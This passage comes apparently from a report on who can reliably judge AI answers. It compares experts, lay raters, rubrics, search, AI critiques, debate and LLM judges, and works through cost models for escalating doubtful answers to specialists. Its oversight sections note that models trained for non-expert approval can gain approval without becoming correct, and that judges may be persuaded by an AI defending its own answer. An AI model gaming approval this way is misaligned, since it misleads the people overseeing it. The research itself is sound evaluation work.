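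Schneiders and colleagues measured willingness to act but had no one rate accuracy, so their averages can't show how often lay participants preferred worse advice. Preferring AI isn't always a sign of poor judgement, because specialists sometimes prefer it too. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026), 16 professors compared answers to students' questions about contract law without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Stanford Law School, *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*) and flagged its answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often than their peers' (Stanford University, 2026). Explaining contract law to a student is an easier test than advising a client whose account of the facts may be incomplete, but the result rules out any general claim that only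 lay people prefer AI answers.

Hiding the source matters for specialists as well. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), 75 lawyers and law students clearly preferred legal documents they believed a person had written. Like the physicians in Shekar's study, they seem to have judged the label as well as the text. A company that tells its expert raters which answers came from AI may therefore get a worse reference standard.

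People without legal expertise can grade legal answers consistently if they are given the correct ones. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the authors used an official answer and the relevant documents to mark GPT-4o's answers to questions about legislation as correct or incorrect. Their kappa was 0.88, which shows that they agreed with each other, though a lawyer might have caught mistakes they both made. As with the physics mark scheme, much of the expertise was in the material they were given.

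### What experts and lay users ask for

Judges also differ in what they think a good answer should contain. For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2026), Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used a dietitian or tutor. Each wrote criteria for answers to three requests, first after reading only the request and again after seeing three AI answers.

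The specialists drew on facts that were not in the request. For a student who had made an algebra mistake, one teacher wanted the answer to say that the student had divided instead of subtracting. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted products with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar, and at least 10% of the daily value for fibre and for protein. A lay user wanted the answer to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. Lay users generally cared more about layout, plain language and cost.

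Anyone can check a cereal box against the dietitian's limits, but a lay user would probably not have thought of those limits. The specialists wrote many of these criteria before they saw an AI answer. Once people had read the answers, the groups' criteria became more alike because everyone was reacting to the same text. This suggests specialists should write down what they expect before reading the output, or they may overlook what it leaves out. With only ten people in each group, the interviews can show what kinds of criteria people suggest but not how common each one is.

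Lay people judge answers partly by criteria of their own. For *Measuring What Matters*, Hagan interviewed 46 members of the public who had tried AI tools for legal help, and asked 21 legal professionals to rank the qualities of a good answer. Accuracy was necessary, but users also needed to know what to do next. "Your landlord is violating tenant laws" may be true without telling a tenant which form to file. Neither users nor professionals gave citations a high priority.

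Lawyers may resist such specific advice. Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, asked legal experts when chatbots should answer legal questions. According to Schneiders and colleagues' summary, they recommended that chatbots give general facts about the law rather than opinions on a person's case. That would reduce the risk of bad advice but withhold much of what Hagan's users wanted. Weighing that risk against what users want is a policy decision that legal knowledge alone can't settle.

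Hagan also found that partly true answers were more dangerous than completely wrong ones, and that the most harmful errors concerned procedure, such as a filing deadline or the name of a court. Generalists could catch many of these procedural errors because courts publish their rules. They would have more trouble catching advice that is legally correct but unwise in practice. For example, tenants in many US states may withhold rent if the landlord fails to make repairs, but landlords often respond by trying to evict them. A lawyer who works with tenants knows this from experience, but a generalist who checked the statute would learn only that withholding rent is legal.

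### Science questions and their answer keys

The usual evidence that outsiders can't judge specialist science comes from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled non-experts, mostly specialists in one of the other sciences, got 34% (guessing would have given 25%), though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question.

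This is a large gap, and the non-experts were very clever and motivated. However, GPQA tests answering rather than judging. A judge of AI output sees a proposed answer, usually with reasons, and can check each step. Some GPQA questions would become much easier with a worked solution, just as checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 is easier than factoring 8,051. Others would remain too hard for non-experts, who can't tell, for example, whether a step in an organic synthesis is plausible. The popular "Diamond" subset also exaggerates the gap, since Rein and colleagues chose its 198 questions partly because most non-experts had got them wrong.

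AI models have since outscored both groups. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its o1 model had beaten PhD-level specialists on the Diamond questions, and the best models now score above 90%. When a specialist and a model disagree on questions like these, the specialist is now more likely to be wrong. Specialists may still help find the model's mistakes, but only by checking its reasoning rather than comparing its answer with their own first guess.

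Answer keys written by specialists contain errors too. Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has 2,500 very hard questions from experts. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's organisers put the figure at about 18% after their own review.

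One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, each of which lasted less than a thousandth of a second. Chemists also expect it to be a solid and to react more readily than a noble gas should.

The way the organisers chose questions helps explain the errors. They accepted only questions that leading AI models had failed, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Reviewers also didn't have to check the full reasoning if it would take more than five minutes, and even specialists can't verify much in that time. A generalist with a few hours and access to reference books might have caught the error in the oganesson question.

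### When specialists disagree

Experts agree with each other especially little when rating AI answers about mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with problems such as psychosis, addiction and suicidal thoughts. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then separately scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight scales, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

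Jafari and colleagues measured agreement using the *intraclass correlation*, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight scales, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

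These figures make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was. On average, a psychiatrist's score was only about half a point from the mean of the three psychiatrists' scores. If most of the responses were of similar quality, the intraclass correlation would be low even with careful raters, because there was little real difference to detect.

But on the scale for whether the AI was clear about its limits, the disagreement was plainly about standards. One psychiatrist gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of the responses a 2. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first nearly always gave a 2.

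More training wouldn't make a generalist match both standards. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such scores produces a compromise that no psychiatrist believes in, which is true on this scale, so a developer has to choose one standard. If it chooses the stricter one, people without clinical training can check whether the reminder is there. Disagreements about how directive a chatbot should be with someone who may be suicidal are harder, because the answer depends partly on what would happen to that person next.

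Legal experts agree more, at least on exam answers. For *GreekBarBench* (2025), two Greek lawyers scored AI answers to bar exam questions for use of the facts, laws cited and analysis. Their agreement was 0.74 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. Three experts who scored law exam answers from 0 to 10 for *LEXam* (2025) had a weighted kappa of 0.49, and their scores differed by about two points on average. They mostly agreed about which answers were better (a correlation of 0.70) but less about what score each deserved. A generalist whose scores differed from one of these experts' by two points on average would be about as close to that expert as another expert was.

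OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, covers a wider range of work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Pairs of graders agreed 71% of the time. If there were only two possible verdicts and graders' mistakes were independent, each grader would have been right about 82% of the time. A generalist who was right 75% of the time would then agree with a professional on 66% of comparisons, only five points less than another professional would.

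Professionals also respond to presentation. OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original test, did especially well on the look of its documents and slides, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Layout is part of good professional work, so professionals may be right to reward it, but their preference for one piece of work doesn't show that its content was more accurate.

### How much expertise a scientific report needs

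"Expert" can also mean either someone in the right field or someone who works on the exact question. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tested whether the difference matters for judging long AI-written reports on scientific questions, mostly in computer science. Their five annotators had research degrees and took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports. Two annotators gave the same verdict on a pair of reports only 55% of the time, counting it as a disagreement when only one of them called a tie. With more lenient scoring of those cases, agreement rose to 83%, so the annotators seldom chose opposite winners.

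In a study by Hwang and colleagues, annotators in the "near-expert" condition chose existing questions in or close to their field. In the "deep-expert" condition, they wrote new questions about topics they knew in depth, often from their own research. Their overall preferences matched an AI judge's 65% of the time in the near-expert condition and 57% in the deep-expert condition. The researchers conclude that the AI judge rates like someone with general knowledge of the field rather than a specialist in the topic.

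The eight-point gap could easily be chance, since one condition had only 60 comparisons and the other had 75. The two conditions also differed in their questions and in one of the AI systems. The AI judge actually agreed more with the deep experts (55%) than with the near-experts (43%) on whether each passage was relevant.

In a follow-up, annotators reviewed cases where they had disagreed with the AI judge about relevance, and read its reasons. Near-experts accepted its verdict more often than deep experts, who were more likely to say that either view was reasonable. The near-experts may have been wrong more often in the first place, or they may have been easier to persuade. The same uncertainty would apply to generalists who read an AI system's defence of its own answer, since they would know even less than the near-experts.

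### Software that passes its tests

The SWE-bench Verified benchmark gives an AI system a real bug from an open-source project and runs tests to check whether its change fixes the bug. But project maintainers care about more than whether a change passes the tests.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared passing automated tests with satisfying a project's maintainers in a study published in March 2026. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes written by AI systems released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some broke other parts of the program or didn't fully solve the problem, and others were too poorly written to maintain.

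Maintainers' judgments are imperfect too. They approved only about 68% of the changes METR showed them that human programmers had written and the projects had accepted in the past. METR's estimate that maintainers would reject half of the AI changes that pass the tests already allows for this inconsistency. The AI systems also had just one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the work. The result shows that passing tests is a lower standard than acceptance, but it doesn't show that AI systems can't meet the higher one, and newer systems may do better.

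A skilled programmer from outside the project would be somewhere between a generalist and an expert here. They could probably see that code was repetitive or hard to follow, but they might not know that the project avoids a certain library or plans to replace the file next month. Some of this knowledge is in the project's guidelines, which an outsider can read, but the rest is in old discussions and the maintainers' memories.

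### Mathematical counterexamples and proofs

Some mathematical results are hard to find but easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns functions built from polynomials, such as the one that turns (x, y) into (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant describes how such a function stretches space near each point, and in this example it is 1 everywhere. The function is also reversible, because the output (u, v) can only have come from the input (u − v², v). The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function will reverse the original.

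In July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, though brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Verifying such a counterexample requires calculating the determinant and showing that two different inputs give the same output, so the function has no inverse. Algebra software can do both. A generalist who knows some calculus could confirm the result without knowing why so many mathematicians had failed to find it.

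One bad step anywhere can ruin a long proof, so a judge has to check all of it. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, the conjecture that equal balls can't be packed more densely than grocers stack oranges. The proof was hundreds of pages long and relied on extensive computer calculation. After several years' work, a panel of 12 specialist referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check everything. Generalists couldn't have checked a proof that specialists couldn't fully check in that time.

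Hales and his colleagues then rewrote the proof in a formal language so that a computer could check every step, finishing in 2014. Nobody needs to judge the reasoning in a proof like this, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. But somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

Small differences in a formal statement can change the theorem completely. In Lean, a language that many mathematicians use for formal proofs, 3 minus 5 equals 0 if the numbers are defined as natural numbers, because these can't be negative. A statement that looks like ordinary arithmetic may therefore mean something else. A theorem can also be true only because its conditions contradict each other. Any claim about "every even prime number greater than 2" is true, since no such number exists, and a computer will accept a proof of it.

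A generalist who learned Lean could catch both of these mistakes. But confirming that a page of definitions captures a modern idea in geometry requires a specialist in that field. This check is still far less work than refereeing the proof, because the specialist only has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on.

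## Experiments that train, equip or combine non-expert judges

Formal proof reduces the specialist's job to reading a statement and its definitions. Medical answers and legal briefs can't be formally proved, but an employer can still save a specialist's time by training generalists, giving them an expert's checklist, letting them look things up or get help from an AI system, and sending only the doubtful answers to a specialist. Researchers have mostly tested these steps one at a time, with different people and tasks, so their gains can't simply be added together.

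### Training

Recognising AI-written text is a useful test of training because the researcher knows who wrote each text. It is a different skill from judging a text's quality, but both require careful reading.

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked workers on Mechanical Turk whether stories, news articles and recipes of about 100 words came from a person or a language model. The workers were right 58% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 50% of the time, no better than chance, when it was GPT-3. New groups then received one of three kinds of brief training before judging the GPT-3 texts.

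| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Written advice on what to look for | 52% |
| Three practice texts, with answers and explanations | 55% |
| Three practice pairs, one text by a person and one by AI | 53% |

Only the practice texts made a statistically significant difference. With them, the share of workers' reasons that concerned the content of the text doubled to 50%, while fewer concerned grammar and style, which GPT-3 had already mastered. Content was a better guide, but the workers still usually couldn't tell whether GPT-3 had written a text.

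Longer practice with feedback works better. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers, nearly all with degrees, saw 17 pairs of short texts, each with one by a person and one by GPT-4o. People who learned the right answer after every pair averaged 65% correct, compared with 55% for those who learned the answers only at the end. The fitted trend implies that accuracy in the first group rose from roughly 55% on the first pair to nearly 75% on the last.

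Feedback also corrected overconfidence. Without feedback, people did worse than chance when they felt most certain. Many assumed that a human had written the more readable text, and they had no feedback to correct them.

Some people can recognize AI-written text without training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge whether AI had written each of 60 articles, half of which were by GPT-4o. Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones. Five who often used it flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones. These five then judged 300 articles by several models, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one.

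This shows the value of selection more than training. One of the first five freelancers scored almost perfectly, so the researchers recruited four more with similar backgrounds, and all of them did well. The comparison with Clark's workers is also inexact, because Russell's freelancers read articles of up to 1,000 words, earned $2 for each and had to explain each verdict in a paragraph.

A rater's skill can fail when the AI model changes. One of the five caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three sets, but only 17% when a newer model, o1-Pro, wrote them, and none when the researchers told o1-Pro to disguise its style. The majority vote made up for this person's misses. An employer who relies on individual raters would need to test them again whenever the AI models change.

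Russell and colleagues tried to pass the skill on by compiling the freelancers' explanations into a guidebook and giving it to GPT-4o. Its detection rate rose only from 71% to 76%, and its false alarms also rose. Evidently, either most of what the freelancers could do wasn't in the guidebook, or GPT-4o couldn't apply it.

### Marking with an expert's rubric

Rubrics also put expertise in writing, but for one question at a time. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test medical answers. It has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion describes one thing a response might do and carries positive or negative points. The marker decides only whether the response meets each criterion.

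Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a sudden, very severe headache. A physician might write criteria that award 10 points for telling the person to get emergency care and 5 for asking about a recent head injury, and deduct 8 for blaming stress. A response that recommends emergency care but also blames stress, and doesn't ask about an injury, gets 2 of the 15 available points, or 13%. Few people could write these criteria, but anyone who can read could use them to mark the response.

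Other criteria are harder to mark. To apply "Gives medically accurate advice", the marker must already know which advice is accurate. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much specific criteria help, using 490 pairs of correct and incorrect medical answers. Three AI models of different ability marked the answers with rubrics that ranged from generic to very specific. The stronger models were much better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones with the generic rubric, but the gap narrowed with specific rubrics. No people took part, but specific criteria should help human generalists in the same way, because the marker doesn't have to supply the facts.

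Physicians disagree about HealthBench's criteria as well. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed 60,896 physician marks on the 34 criteria that HealthBench shares across many conversations. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so few of them were consistently strict or lenient. The odds of a split were about two and a half times as high if the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, but no higher if the medicine itself was uncertain. Writing clearer test conversations could therefore improve agreement a little, whoever does the marking.

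Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, compared lay people's ratings of AI replies with those of clinically trained raters. They had GPT-5.6 reply to posts from people in distress, sometimes in the role of a close friend or a therapist. A clinical psychologist helped design a rubric covering nine behaviours in three groups: soothing the person, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the person's account of what happened and who was to blame. Two clinically trained raters used the rubric, and 94 American adults used a simplified version. About three lay people rated each reply, and the table compares their majority verdict with the trained raters' verdict in cases where both trained raters agreed.

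| Behaviour | Lay majority noticed it when present | Lay majority correct when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% |
| Offering another view | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing the person's account | 60% | 86% |

Lay people missed 40% of the endorsements. These misses matter because a warm reply that agrees a friend has betrayed you may make a bad interpretation harder to give up. The figure comes from only 30 instances, so the true miss rate could be from about 25% to 58%. The trained raters also found endorsement hard to judge, with a weighted kappa of only 0.40 between them, and the table leaves out the cases they disagreed on.

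The lay people had no practice, so trained generalists might do better, and a larger panel might also help. Individual marks for endorsement had a reliability of 0.08. By the formula used earlier for readers of fiction, averaging three people's marks raises this to about 0.21, and averaging 19 people's marks raises it to about 0.62. Even these unreliable marks gave more information than asking for an overall opinion. GPT-5.6 endorsed people's accounts more often when replying as a friend than as a therapist, but lay people rated the two kinds of reply about equally helpful.

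Rubric writers can easily leave out things they know. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), researchers held workshops with community members, wrote rubrics from what they learned, and had people without subject expertise apply them. These non-experts fell back on their own interpretations, whereas the rubric writers could remember which visual details the community members had pointed to. Trying out a rubric on a few outsiders first would reveal such gaps.

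Experts also write different rubrics for the same task. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people trained in grading business school cases wrote an average of 10.7 criteria per question, and any two of them differed by 3.6 criteria on average. For one case, their scores ranged from 0% to 100%. A generalist who follows a rubric perfectly therefore reproduces one expert's opinion of what matters.

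Some criteria are badly written. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used an AI model to look for faults in HealthBench Professional, a version of the benchmark for clinicians' questions. The model flagged 29.6% of the criteria for bundling several requirements and 65.4% as misaligned or too rigid, though the rate for bundling depended heavily on which model did the checking. If a bundled criterion requires the drug, the dose and the main side effects, a marker has no correct way to score an answer that gives only two of them.

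### Errors that nobody wrote a criterion for

A rubric's main weakness is that its writers must foresee what might go wrong. Farrow and colleagues tested this by planting a single error in AI answers to medical questions and leaving the rest unchanged. The errors included wrong doses, missing safeguards and invented studies. Clinicians reviewed a sample and concluded in 80% of their reviews that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. AI models then marked the original and altered answers with each benchmark's own rubrics.

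The most common result was a tie. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored the same as the safe version. The researchers summarise the results with a measure called AUROC, which counts a win for the original answer as 1 and a tie as a half. If W, T and L are the shares of wins, ties and losses:

AUROC = W + T/2

W − L = 2 × AUROC − 1

HealthBench had an AUROC of 0.599, so the original answer scored higher than the altered one only about 20 percentage points more often than it scored lower. The result for HealthBench Professional was close to chance. Its questions have about two criteria on average, compared with about 11 in HealthBench.

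The rubrics worked best on mistakes that physicians expect, such as telling someone to wait when they need urgent care. They worked badly on wrong doses and numerical thresholds, because nobody can list every wrong number in advance. HealthBench's criteria also mostly describe what an answer should contain. Of the criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* applied to Google's AI Overviews, 70% described content to include and 30% described content to avoid.

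Rubrics therefore work well alongside looking things up, because a rubric can list warnings that a fact-checker wouldn't know were missing. An employer could also ask markers to report anything else that seems wrong, though this again depends on what the marker knows.

The same problem affects AI-written research papers. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists helped to build rubrics before seeing any of the papers. When the AI models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 applied the rubrics, 88% to 95% of their ratings were consistent with the scientists' own. But the scientists also made criticisms that no criterion covered, especially of the papers they criticised most. One objected that the authors didn't lead the reader through the findings. Another accepted that a paper compared its method with earlier ones, but said the comparison didn't explain why the method took the form it did. The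 AI judge found the comparison satisfactory, and generalists could also confirm that it was there.

### Search, critiques and debate

Access to sources helps if the judge knows what to look for. In a 2023 experiment with 80 crowd workers, Chenglei Si and colleagues gave some workers search results and others a ChatGPT explanation to help them check facts. Both groups were about equally accurate. Workers with explanations were faster, but they relied on the explanations too much when those were wrong. On the GPQA science questions described earlier, skilled outsiders scored far below specialists even after half an hour of web searching.

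Farrow and colleagues automated the search. They took 380 pairs in which the rubric had given the original and altered answers the same score, and had an AI system split each altered answer into separate claims and search for evidence on each. It flagged the planted error in about 78% of the pairs, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the original answers, so some may have contained real errors, but a person would have to check every flag to find out.

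People can also start from an AI system's verdict and check it. In *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had trained assessors judge whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence in an AI answer. Assessors who did not see GPT-4o's verdict matched it 56% of the time, while others, who worked on different topics and saw the verdict first, matched it 72% of the time. Kappa, calculated from the published figures, was about 0.33 for the first group and 0.57 for the second.

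The increase could mean that GPT-4o's verdicts corrected the assessors' mistakes or that the assessors simply deferred to GPT-4o. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Another person re-examined cases in which GPT-4o and an unaided assessor had disagreed, and sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and the assessor 31%. The assessors had sometimes overlooked a supporting statement in the middle of a passage or relied on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o made mistakes too, such as ignoring the end of a sentence. The assessors who saw its verdicts also kept overruling its most serious apparent mistakes. Training, clear definitions and a second reader can evidently improve judgments on a task like this, in which everything the judge needs is on the page.

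AI critiques point out possible faults instead of giving a verdict. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people who read a model's critiques noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries. In 2024, OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. People working with it found about as many bugs as it found alone, and reported fewer that didn't exist. Those reviewers could read code, though, and a generalist might not be able to tell a real bug from an invented one.

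In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. The best-known trial, by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), used questions about short stories. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The debaters had read the story and could quote from it, but the judges had no access to the text. Most of them could presumably have answered the questions if they had read it too. The trial therefore shows that debate can pass on facts a judge hasn't seen, but gives little evidence about whether it helps when a judge can't follow the technical arguments.

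Later research suggests that this distinction matters. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker AI models as judges. Debate clearly helped when the judge couldn't see the text, but results were mixed when the judge had all the information and was just less capable. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19, on which many already held strong views. These judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. This setup is closer to real judging, but public claims about COVID-19 are much easier to follow than, for example, a dispute over a step in an organic synthesis.

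Training models to win the approval of non-experts, whether with answers, critiques or debates, can raise approval without improving correctness.

### AI models as judges

An *LLM judge*, a large language model that rates AI output, costs less than an expert or a non-expert. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The experts and GPT-4 chose the better of two AI answers to 25 requests in each field. Ten lay people per field later did the same.

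| Share of choices that matched | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with specialists | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4, without that instruction, with specialists | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, without that instruction, with lay people | 80% | 80% |

The often-quoted figures of 68% and 64% are not as low as they look, because the specialists' agreement with one another was only seven or eight points higher. The more worrying result is that GPT-4 agreed with lay people much more often than with specialists. It tended to prefer detailed answers, while the psychologists worried that too much detail could confuse or alarm a patient. It also overlooked harmful advice. One psychologist objected strongly to an answer that told someone what condition they probably had from a few vague symptoms. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that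 GPT-4's preferences were closer to lay people's because its developers had trained it mostly on lay people's feedback.

Newer LLM judges can agree more closely with experts than with lay people. In Chi and colleagues' study of emotional support, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 had weighted kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 with the average of the two trained raters, but only 0.30 to 0.42 with the average of the lay people. Part of this gap is noise, because the lay people's marks were too inconsistent for anyone to agree with them closely. The newer models also had a different task from GPT-4. GPT-4 had to choose the better answer overall, which depends on taste as well as knowledge, whereas the newer models had to judge whether a reply contained behaviours defined in a rubric. Because the models were also two years newer, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the rubric.

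Other results vary by task.

- On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, according to Borgohain and Mariathas.
- *CQA-Eval* (2025) reports the same for GPT-4o on the correctness and relevance of long clinical answers.
- For *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026), LLM judges compared responses written for particular online communities. They matched the majority of three experts on each community about 78% of the time.
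- In *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, the best of five models matched clinicians on only four of 11 criteria for answers to Rwandan health workers. GPT-5 was consistently too harsh and Gemini 2.5 Pro too lenient, and results were worse in Kinyarwanda than in English.
- Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, had four models label texts in finance, law and biomedicine. They gave the same label as specialists 64% to 69% of the time on average, and models that reasoned at length were rarely significantly better.

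Most of these models are a year or more old, so the figures probably understate what the best current models can do. The variation between tasks may persist in newer models. A judge that works on clinical answers in English may not work on contracts or in another language.

Combining several LLM judges helps less than combining people whose mistakes are independent, because the models seem to share many of their errors. Qwen and Claude agreed with each other (0.75 to 0.78) more closely than either agreed with the trained raters. In the Rwandan study, panels of models matched clinicians on only one more criterion than the best single model did.

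Developers can test an LLM judge before trusting it. The tool in *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) tries three candidate judges on a sample that people have already labelled. If none of them agrees closely enough with the people, the tool withholds the automated score and asks for human review. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) first checks that experts can apply the standards consistently, then requires the LLM judge to have an F1 score above 0.70 on answers it hasn't seen before. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are really flawed, with recall, the share of flawed answers that the judge flags:

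F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge that never raises a false alarm but catches only 54% of flawed answers would also pass this test, with an F1 of 0.70. Anyone using such a threshold for medical or legal answers should set a separate limit on the share of flawed answers a judge can miss.

### Sending doubtful answers to specialists

A company can combine the two kinds of judge by having generalists read everything and specialists read only what the generalists flag. The savings depend on how many flaws the generalists catch, as an invented example shows.

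Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI answers are seriously flawed. A generalist's review costs $2 per answer and a specialist's costs $30. For simplicity, assume specialists never make mistakes. Having specialists review all 1,000 answers would cost $30,000. Generalists wrongly flag 15% of the 900 sound answers, and they catch either 80% or 30% of the flawed ones.

| | Generalists catch 80% | Generalists catch 30% |
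|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers flagged | 80 | 30 |
| Sound answers flagged | 135 | 135 |
| Generalist review | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Specialist review | $6,450 | $4,950 |
| Total cost | $8,450 | $6,950 |
| Flawed answers that pass | 20 | 70 |

In the first case, the company removes 80% of the flaws for 28% of the cost of having specialists read everything. In the second, 70 flawed answers pass but the company spends $1,500 less, so a manager who looked only at spending would prefer the worse generalists.

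Specialists can't tell which case holds from the flagged answers alone. They also have to audit some of the answers that passed. In the first case, 20 of the 785 passed answers are flawed (2.5%), and in the second, 70 of 835 are (8.4%). Without that audit, if specialists confirm 30 flaws among the flagged answers, the generalists may have caught 30 out of 100 or 30 out of 38.

A random audit of 100 passed answers costs $3,000. On average, it would find two or three flaws in the first case and about eight in the second. The company could decide in advance to reject the generalists if the audit finds five or more flaws. It would then reject the good generalists about 10% of the time and accept the bad ones about 6% of the time. With the audit, the first case costs $11,450, still far less than $30,000.

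The company can also use the audit to estimate the miss rate. If specialists find eight flaws in 100 of the 835 passed answers, about 67 of the 835 are probably flawed. Since the generalists caught 30, the estimated miss rate is 67 / (67 + 30), or 69%. Because the audit found only eight flaws, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 50% to 80%, but that is precise enough to reject a claim that the generalists catch most flaws.

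Real judges may fall between the two cases. Chi and colleagues' lay panels caught 60% of endorsements and wrongly reported one 14% of the time. If three people per answer achieved the same rates here at $2 each, the total would be $11,580 before any audit, and 40 flaws would be missed. If the rates of Farrow's automated search carried over, it would catch about 78% of the flaws but send more than half of the answers to specialists, who would charge over $17,000 to read them.

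Spending more on the first stage may be worthwhile. At $40 an hour, $2 buys three minutes of a generalist's time, which is hardly enough to look anything up. Fifteen minutes would cost $10 per answer and raise the total in the first case to $16,450. The extra money would be well spent if it helped generalists catch 80% of flaws instead of 30%, but wasted if only a specialist would suspect the flaws. A small trial with a specialist audit could show which is true before the company pays for the extra time on all 1,000 answers.

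Szymanski and colleagues propose another way to divide the work, in which LLM judges eliminate the weakest AI models and specialists compare the rest. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025), the researchers themselves judged 30 pairs of answers that crowd workers had found hard to decide. As with the National Archives' search results, passing on only the hard cases can't catch a flaw that every worker misses. The text itself isn't much help in choosing cases for specialists either. Borgohain and Mariathas used features such as length and wording to predict which HealthBench cases would divide physicians, and did only slightly better than chance.

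Even if all 100 audited answers are sound, up to about 3% of the other passed answers (about 20 in this example) could be flawed. The specialists can also make mistakes, and they may read less carefully if they know that an answer has already passed. The company can reduce this risk by mixing passed and flagged answers and not telling the specialists which are which.
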